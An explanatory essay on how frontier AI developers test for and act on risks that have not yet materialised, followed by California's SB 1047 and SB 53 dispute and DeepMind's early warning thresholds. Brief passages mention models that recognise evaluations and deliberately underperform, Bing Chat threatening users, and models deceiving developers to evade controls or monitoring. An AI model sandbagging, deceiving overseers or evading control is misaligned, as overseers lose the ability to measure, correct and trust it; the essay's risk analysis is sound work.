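# How AI developers gather evidence of emerging risks and act on it before harm occurs

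## What counts as evidence about a harm that has not yet happened

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking critical computer systems, or automating AI research faster than anyone can oversee it. Most of these harms have never happened, so a developer has to base its decisions on tests, expert opinion and early records of use, rather than on counts of past accidents, which an aviation regulator can use. It usually has to make these decisions before it releases the model.

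Developers set out how they will do this in published policies, whose names vary by company but which outside researchers call frontier safety policies or frameworks. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that the signatories undertook to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve of the twenty had published a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do and that proposed such policies in 2023. METR's online index, *Frontier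 AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories without a published policy (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) and two partial cases (IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still gave the figure as twelve in July 2026.

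### Harm, ability and conjecture

People arguing about these risks often conflate evidence that a harm has occurred, evidence that a model could contribute to a harm, and conjecture. An example of the first would be investigators finding that an AI model wrote part of the code an intruder used to shut down a hospital's network. An example of the second would be novices who have the model getting further through a laboratory protocol than novices who do not. A claim is conjecture if nobody has named an observation that would count for or against it.

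Nearly everything that developers call evidence of severe risk concerns what a model is able to do. Test results are stronger evidence than conjecture because the test could have shown that the model lacked the ability, but they don't show whether anyone will use it to cause harm. To estimate risk from a test score, an analyst also needs to know how many people might try, how likely they are to want to, and how often they would succeed outside the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists these quantities and states that there is no agreed method for combining them.

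Developers can turn conjecture into something testable. Magic, a company that builds coding models, named four threats in its policy, marked biological weapons as only a potential one, and promised to develop detailed tests for all of them before deploying a frontier coding model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's criteria for deciding which conjectures deserve this effort. A risk belongs in a company's framework if the model adds to what people can already do, if the harm would be severe and large in scale, if there is a credible pathway to it, and if the harm could be sudden or irreversible. A credible pathway can still be unlikely. The Forum admits that developers judge credibility on limited evidence and have to avoid "becoming overly speculative", but it offers no rule for where that begins. Waiting is most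 dangerous when harm could be sudden or irreversible, which is why policy writers speak of an evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

### From threat model to safeguard

Analysts start with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a model could contribute to a specific severe harm. To build it, they take a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask where an AI model would help. They also take a model's abilities and ask who could misuse them. In one of Meta's scenarios, small cells of people with low or moderate skill consistently carry out complex biological protocols in a laboratory.

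The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The field often describes such comparisons in terms of uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it, and marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. Google DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds, which leave time to prepare before a model reaches the main one.

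The next kind of evidence is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Few models go through the full set of tests. During training, developers track early indicators that are easy to measure, such as scores on standard question sets, and reserve the more demanding tests for models that exceed the usual trend. Automated comparisons take days. Closer tests of particular skills take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early results look worrying.

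If the developer is confident that the model is below the threshold, a finding called a rule-out, it can release the model without the extra measures. If it cannot rule the ability out, it adds safeguards, which include refusals, classifiers that block dangerous requests, limits on access, security against theft, and monitoring. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. Some developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At OpenAI, a "High" model needs safeguards before release, while a "Critical" one also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It suits harms that have not happened because a company can commit to a response without first settling how soon the danger will arrive.

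After releasing a model, developers can learn where customers have built it into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Oxford, distinguishes these three kinds of information. Little of this information reaches the public. Some companies release summary statistics on use, and most incident reporting is voluntary.

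The last step is revision, and companies revise often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from v1.0 to v3.4. *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces the changelog of Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic revised that framework's risk tiers in all four categories of severe risk in March 2026, its thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons in June, and the automated research threshold again in July. A company should change a threshold when it has better evidence, but a threshold binds the company less if the company can move it as its models get close. Outsiders need to know the company's reasons to tell which kind of change it has made. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier revisions across the industry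 and found commitments that had weakened without clear justification.

### What each kind of test can show

The Frontier Model Forum sorts developers' tests into three classes, which run from cheap and indirect to expensive and realistic.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the company considered safe to release, the company treats the new model as safe too. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that is scored automatically; LAB-Bench, for instance, covers practical biology research. The comparison is quick and works well for smaller models. However, any mistake in the original judgement carries over to the new one, and the method doesn't work at the frontier, where the new model outscores all earlier ones. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing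 between top models once their scores are near perfect, and the Forum acknowledges that developers often do too little to check whether a benchmark measures what they want it to.

A more targeted method is the bottleneck assessment, in which experts identify the steps that stop most would-be attackers and testers check whether the model gets people past them. Testers can't ask a model to help make a real pathogen, so they use a proxy task, a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one. For example, they may compare the model's answers to virology troubleshooting questions with those of professionals, or run "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system. Both the bottleneck and the pass mark are chosen by expert judgement. If the experts pick the wrong bottleneck, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker by another route.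 Testers also tend to examine one model at a time, while an attacker could take ideas from one model and working instructions from another.

A threat simulation assessment plays through a large part of the scenario. For biology this is usually a human uplift trial, in which organisers give one group of novices the model and a control group ordinary internet resources, then compare how far each group gets through a sequence of laboratory steps. For cyberattack, testers can leave out the human participants and let the model look for vulnerabilities and exploit them from start to finish in a test environment. This is the most direct evidence of ability that developers have, but it can overstate or understate the danger. It may overstate it because the organisers of a trial supply a laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to obtain alone. It may understate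 it because a small trial can miss a real effect in the statistical noise. Such studies are also expensive, and the Forum suggests running them periodically on representative models instead of on every release.

Two kinds of evidence fall outside these classes. The first is expert judgement, which developers use where data is missing. When they put numbers on a risk, the numbers often come from consulting experts, with no historical record to support them. The second is records of real use and incidents, which are the only direct evidence of harm that has occurred. These records arrive late and are incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the public incident databases rest largely on voluntary reports, so they favour incidents that attracted attention, and that no database can contain an event without precedent. The records may be most useful as a check on the tests, since they can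 show that people have found a use for a model that its testers never tried.

### Why a failed test proves little

Completing a task shows that a model can do that task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound because the model can do at least this much. Success on a proxy task does not establish whether the ability carries over to the real one. A failure is much harder to interpret, partly for simple statistical reasons.

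Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with some unknown probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run of failures, set this expression equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With ten attempts, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.741, so *p* is about 26%. If the true rate were higher than that, ten straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95% upper bound, and for larger numbers of attempts it is close to 3 divided by *n*.

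| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A tester who reports no success in ten attempts has not ruled out a model that succeeds one time in four. A hundred failures are stronger evidence, but they still don't rule out a true success rate of 3%. At that rate, a person who made another hundred attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, which is a high risk if one success is enough to do the damage.

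The formula also assumes conditions that most tests don't meet. Ten runs of the same task with the same prompt are hardly independent, because a missing tool or a badly worded instruction can make all ten fail. More seriously, *p* describes the model only in the tester's setup. Elicitation is the effort made in a test to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools or further training. When it is weak, the calculation gives an upper bound on the model's success rate in that setup, not on what it could achieve with better elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart cite an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of vulnerability. Then researchers on a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it. It exploited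 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several, an ability that more trials in the original setup would not have revealed.

Good testers try to draw out whatever capabilities a determined attacker could. They keep versions of the model that rarely refuse, train them further on the skill being tested, and allow for techniques that outsiders will discover after release. Only seven of the twelve policies METR compared include a commitment to this kind of elicitation.

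Opinions differ on how much a model's failure shows after all this effort. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that behavioural tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. The Forum accepts a sufficiently careful negative result as grounds for ruling out a dangerous ability, for example when novices using the model still perform well below expert level on the key technical tasks. The two positions are closer on misuse, where testers only have to get more out of the model than attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, though they think current tests fall short of it. A well-equipped team with a model that rarely refuses requests can probably outdo an amateur, but it may not outdo a state, and it loses its advantage once anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained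 model. This reasoning gives little reassurance about harm a model might do on its own initiative, because the model may be able to use abilities its testers never found. It may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and deliberately do badly.

### Where the practice departs from established risk management

Older safety-critical industries express risk as the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood, and they set numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. OpenAI's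 "High" threshold describes what a novice could do with a model's help, but doesn't estimate how many novices would try or how many people would die.

The Forum's explanation is that nuclear engineers have failure rates for their components and AI developers have nothing comparable. This accounts for the missing forecasts but not the missing limits, since a company can state how much risk it would accept without knowing how much it is taking. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave every company less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance. They found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise found no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or for linking AI abilities to it.

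Marginal risk raises a different problem, because the baseline can move. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021 and Anthropic has used a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compares a model with whatever is currently available, including models that anyone can download. With a moving baseline, five successive models could each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one without any single release looking alarming, yet the total increase would be 61%. The Forum calls this "risk creep" and has no settled remedy. A fixed baseline avoids this, but leaves a careful company holding back abilities that its competitors already sell.

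Ziosi and colleagues find that companies also often leave out safety margins when they apply their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave room between a model's measured ability and the limit, to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that people get around. Leaving out that margin is hard to defend when measured performance has jumped from 5% to 71% on an unchanged model.

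In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, company policies scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The scores cover only written commitments, and actual practice may be better or worse. The industry is young, and even a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score only 54%. Independent checking is among the weakest areas. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas a frontier AI developer typically sets its own threshold, runs many of the tests itself and decides whether the model has passed. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), which grades companies on safety, judged the external reviews of frontier models "far from independent". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) also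 reports that a review against the STREAM reporting standard found no model report that met all the standard's criteria for chemical and biological tests.

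## California's dispute over how much evidence AI law needs

A company that writes its own safety policy decides how much evidence it needs before adding a safeguard. A legislature's decision binds every developer the law covers, including those that think the evidence is weak. California, which by its governor's count was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in 2024, publicly debated for a year how much evidence an AI law needs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier AI in September 2024, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. He then asked a group of academics what the evidence supported, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower bill.

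### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, developers would have needed a comprehensive set of safety protocols before they started training. A new state board would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. While the legislature was still considering SB 1047, the committee described the bill's subject as AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

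*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter to Governor Newsom from opponents of California's AI bill. Zoe Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties or created weapons.

Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with them only in part. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public, and that California might well need its own rules if Congress did nothing. But he said those rules "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he did not think this bill was informed by an analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading. He also argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller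 and more specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Here he was himself predicting harm that had not happened, and he cited no test results to support the prediction. He also did not say what finding would have been enough for him to sign the bill.

Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence. Newsom announced that he would work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024).

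### The case for a high standard of evidence

The best argument for waiting is that nobody can check a probability estimate for an event when nothing like it has ever happened. People can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, but they have no such record for checking a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They argue that estimating the probability of such a risk isn't meaningful because, as Casper and colleagues quote them, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They conclude that policymakers should avoid commitments based on speculative estimates.

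The objection matters because policy can depend entirely on the estimated probability. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and reliably prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. On expected cost alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of disaster is above 2%. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 10%, the rule is a large waste by the first estimate and a bargain by the second, and neither expert has a track record that would help a legislator choose between them.

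Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and Narayanan, made a more limited claim in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks behind it should meet a high evidentiary standard. This leaves room for cheap or reversible measures on weaker evidence. The principle is sensible because companies build their products and investments around a law, and a bad law can be hard to remove. However, people who agree on the principle can still disagree about almost any bill, because they must also decide which policies count as highly committal.

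An AI model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. If 2% of would-be attackers succeed using a search engine and 3% succeed using an AI model, the model adds one percentage point, and regulators who attribute all three to it will overestimate how much safety a rule can provide. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing regulation only after they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. In his view, the discussion of those risks still consisted largely of research questions and hypotheticals.

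Marginal risk is hard to fault as a way of estimating harm, but it's less convincing as a condition that regulators must meet before acting. The direct way to measure it is a human uplift trial, and the companies that a new law would regulate are best placed to run one. If they don't run these trials, or don't publish the results, Casado's condition goes unmet and the law stays as it is. Any estimate of a future model's marginal risk is also a forecast, and Casper and colleagues point out that such forecasts will always be speculative to some degree.

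### Why the available evidence is skewed

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is essential. But they argue that the evidence available at any moment isn't a fair sample of the risks, so a government that acts only on what has already been shown will consistently neglect some risks.

One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and organisational decisions behind it, which other developers could have learned from. Another reason is that some harms are much easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily detect a model making openly hostile statements about a group, and developers can train it to stop, but models trained this way still show subtler biases in the associations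 they make. The paper also cites a review of safety benchmarks by Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked how capable a model was in general.

An unprecedented failure leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that these successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. If each launch carried the same independent risk, the calculation used in the previous section for failed tests shows that nine successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of 28% per launch.

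Casper and colleagues' most pointed argument concerns the motives behind calls for more evidence. They place three unlabelled quotations side by side and ask the reader to guess which one is about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate action, and one from the Lofgren letter. All three ask for better evidence before anyone acts. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the *Path* article's seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. In October 2024 the article gained a general note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't identify them.

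These are good reasons to ask who benefits from delay, but they don't show that the evidence for catastrophic AI risk is strong. A claim can resemble the tobacco industry's and still be true. Tobacco companies were also casting doubt on existing findings, such as a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. For most of the severe harms that AI might cause, no comparable body of findings exists in public or, as far as outsiders can tell, inside the companies. The tobacco comparison is therefore a better argument for making companies disclose what they know than for restricting what they build.

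### Rules on substance and rules on process

Casper and colleagues reach the same conclusion by dividing regulation into two types. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate but not decisive reason to postpone a substantive rule. It is instead a reason to adopt process rules, since requirements to investigate and report are most useful when people know least.

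The distinction also addresses part of Newsom's complaint about scope. Training cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, so a law that used them to ban products would ban some harmless ones. If the law only required registration or a report, the same mistake would leave a harmless company with some unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues call that downside "practically negligible" next to the risks, although they don't estimate it. The argument doesn't help with dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because a registration or reporting rule produces no information about models it doesn't cover.

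The distinction between highly committal regulation and process regulation is also blurry. SB 1047 would have required protocols and audits, which concern how developers work. But its board would also have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, and a protocol that a developer must satisfy before training can stop a model as effectively as a ban. One could reasonably have placed the bill in either category.

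The paper lists 15 process rules meant to produce evidence about whatever risks turn out to exist. They range from government institutes that evaluate models to shutdown procedures and whistleblower protection, and ten of them are requirements to document something or make the documents available. Casper and colleagues emphasize documents because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down a product's dangers, since an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A duty to keep records removes that option, and companies have a reason to behave well in the first place if they know a court or journalist may read those records. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had nine of the 15 measures in place and five more in part. They counted one in the United States, plus two partial measures that existed only as proposals.

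### What the California Report counted as evidence

The group Newsom had asked for advice published its findings in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) addressed what should count as evidence, and their definition was much broader than the one critics of AI regulation had used. They declined to argue for or against any particular bill.

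The California Report starts from the evidence dilemma described in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*: early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but a sudden leap in AI abilities could make later ones impossible. The report recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, as Casado wanted. But it treats the inconclusive evidence on the most severe risks as a reason for rules that generate more evidence.

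The report also rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. It says that evidence-based policy in medicine has often favoured randomised trials, but that the science of AI evaluation is too immature for that approach. It therefore accepts modelling and simulation, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and comparisons with historical cases. Its example is that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. The comparison with AI is limited, because predictions about nuclear weapons rest on well-tested physics, whereas the report says that AI lacks mature scientific foundations. A simulation of an AI cyberattack is evidence, but it depends on assumptions that researchers have had much less opportunity to check.

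The report's energy case shows that modelling can project risks well when its assumptions are good. A 1968 study that the American Petroleum Institute commissioned from the Stanford Research Institute described a 25% rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic, and linked rising levels to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil researchers later made global warming projections that were 63% to 83% accurate, according to the report, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this that governments should use industry's expertise but have independent people check its claims.

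The internet's history shows why the timing of a response to security warnings matters. Researchers were warning about weaknesses in computer systems by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained, and they became harder to fix as more companies and users built on the same design.

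These histories show that there can be good reasons to act even when no harm has been observed, but they don't show how often early warnings are right. The people who gave the warning were correct in all three of the report's main cases, and a fair estimate would also need cases in which experts predicted a disaster that never came. The authors acknowledge that no two situations are entirely parallel, and say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

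The report also drew on nine months of test results that Newsom did not have when he vetoed the bill. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and developers had reported in their own documents that their models were approaching, or might have reached, the levels at which their policies called for stronger safeguards. Most of this evidence came from the companies, which had published it voluntarily, and this was an argument for a law requiring them to keep publishing it.

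### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes its requirements as disclosure, reporting and transparency. The law neither requires state approval of models nor limits what a model may be able to do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" and quoted the same passage on the evidence dilemma that the California Report had used.

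The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, set thresholds and apply safeguards. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical,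 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, serious criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

The 15 aims in Casper and colleagues offer a way to judge how much evidence this will generate.

| Evidence-seeking aim | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Government institute to study and evaluate AI | Nothing equivalent |
| Registration of frontier models | Nothing |
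| Basic information about each model | Intended uses, languages, output types and restrictions, but not scale |
| Internal risk assessments | Summaries, public for released models and confidential for internal use |
| Independent risk assessments | A statement of how far outsiders took part, which can be "not at all" |
| Plans to reduce risk | A published framework that the developer must follow |
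| Regular reports on use after release | Nothing beyond incident reports |
| Security measures | A description of how the developer protects unreleased model weights |
| Computing resources | Nothing |
| Shutdown procedures | Nothing specific, though the framework must cover responses to incidents |
| Access to documents | Redacted versions for the public; the developer keeps the originals for five years |
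| Comparison with competitors' documents in court | Nothing |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Nothing; a separate Californian law covers watermarks |
| Whistleblower protection | Protection for employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Incident reporting | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

On this reading, SB 53 largely meets five of the aims, partly meets four and leaves out six.

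The law also makes marginal risk a legal test. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. Because other foundation models don't count as sources, a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's gives the same answer. This avoids the problem described in the previous section, where each new model looks harmless compared with the one before it. The exemption also covers only information. It arguably wouldn't apply if a model helped a novice work out why a particular experiment had failed, since no website contains that advice in a similar form.

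The definition of a reportable incident is much less useful for early warning. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the late changes that lawmakers made to answer the bill's opponents. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is still reportable before anyone is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to report other serious near misses to the state. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and such reports would be even more useful under a law meant to produce evidence about harms that haven't happened.

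### What disclosure leaves unsettled

Much of the original disagreement goes away when a law requires only disclosure. Casper and colleagues accept weak science as a possible reason to postpone limits on what developers build, and *Path* reserves its high standard for highly committal policy. A duty to publish a risk assessment commits a government to very little. Bommasani, Li, Daniel Ho, Percy Liang and Dawn Song signed the *Path* article and then worked on the California Report, which recommends mandatory transparency. The calibration problem also matters less, because a legislator doesn't need to know whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 10% to ask companies for test results they already have.

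After the change, two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, were still on record against SB 53 in September 2025, while Anthropic supported it. At least some opponents must therefore have had objections to regulation other than a lack of evidence.

The larger dispute now is about verification. An earlier version of the bill required annual third-party audits, a requirement that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection linked to the California Report's recommendations. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers still removed them, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's heavier duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would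 be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. That criticism is fair, given that the law followed a report whose stated ethos was "trust but verify". SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but somebody has to discover that a statement is false, and the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

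The law also doesn't specify what should happen when a disclosed result is alarming. Developers must describe their thresholds, but the law doesn't set them. If a model crosses one, the state can penalise the developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for having a weak framework. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A legislator who wants to impose a limit must still argue about how much evidence is enough. Casper and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, since any stricter rules would come from people who had seen the evidence and found it persuasive.

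### The rules in force by the end of 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and as of December 2026 developers are publishing frameworks and model reports under it. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general have yet to begin their annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, which are due to start on 1 January 2027. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers. The legislature will learn from those recommendations whether the 10²⁶ threshold still picks out the most advanced models.

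In mid-2025, Bommasani and colleagues described bills in New York and Illinois that combined published safety protocols with annual third-party audits. These were still proposals, and an audit requirement can be dropped before a bill becomes law, as happened in California. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) and WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Registration is one of the evidence-seeking aims that SB 53 leaves out.

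The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a risk framework and giving regulators a report on each of their most capable models. These commitments are more substantive than SB 53's requirements because they also include safety margins.

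### The evidence that reaches US regulators

Both sides in California claimed to want policy based on evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined how much evidence people and organisations supply when federal agencies ask for comments on AI. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment, then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant.

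Businesses cited less than every other type of organisation. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and their expected number of research citations was 83% lower than that of website citations. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses and government sources at more than twice the rate.

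Tran and colleagues conclude that the pattern "conflicts deeply" with industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. The conflict is real, but the citation counts only partly support so strong a conclusion. They don't measure how good the evidence is, and the researchers didn't examine what each citation was meant to support. The website category includes technical reports and company blog posts, where frontier AI developers publish many of their most important test results. A company could therefore cite the best available evidence on its model and be counted as citing a website. The comments also cover AI regulation in general, not just catastrophic risk.

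In the study, 41.9% of research citations were to preprints, which are papers that had not yet gone through peer review. That share didn't differ reliably between types of commenter once the researchers accounted for differences between individual organisations. More than half of the 779 organisations and individuals in the self-citation analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them, spread across business, universities, civil society and trade associations, produced 54.8% of all self-citations. Preprints made up 64.1% of businesses' citations of their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities. A regulator who insisted on peer-reviewed research would have to discard about two-fifths of the research that commenters cited, but would otherwise often be relying on work that nobody independent had yet reviewed.

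## Google DeepMind's early warning thresholds

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also sets the lower alert thresholds mentioned earlier, to give itself time to prepare. The approach follows a proposal in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups.

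"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends that developers test whether a model can cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to. The paper defines extreme harm as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It lists nine dangerous abilities, including cyberattack, deception, manipulation, weapons acquisition and AI development. It advises developers to assume that someone will misuse the model, or that the model will pursue goals nobody gave it, and then ask whether its abilities would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

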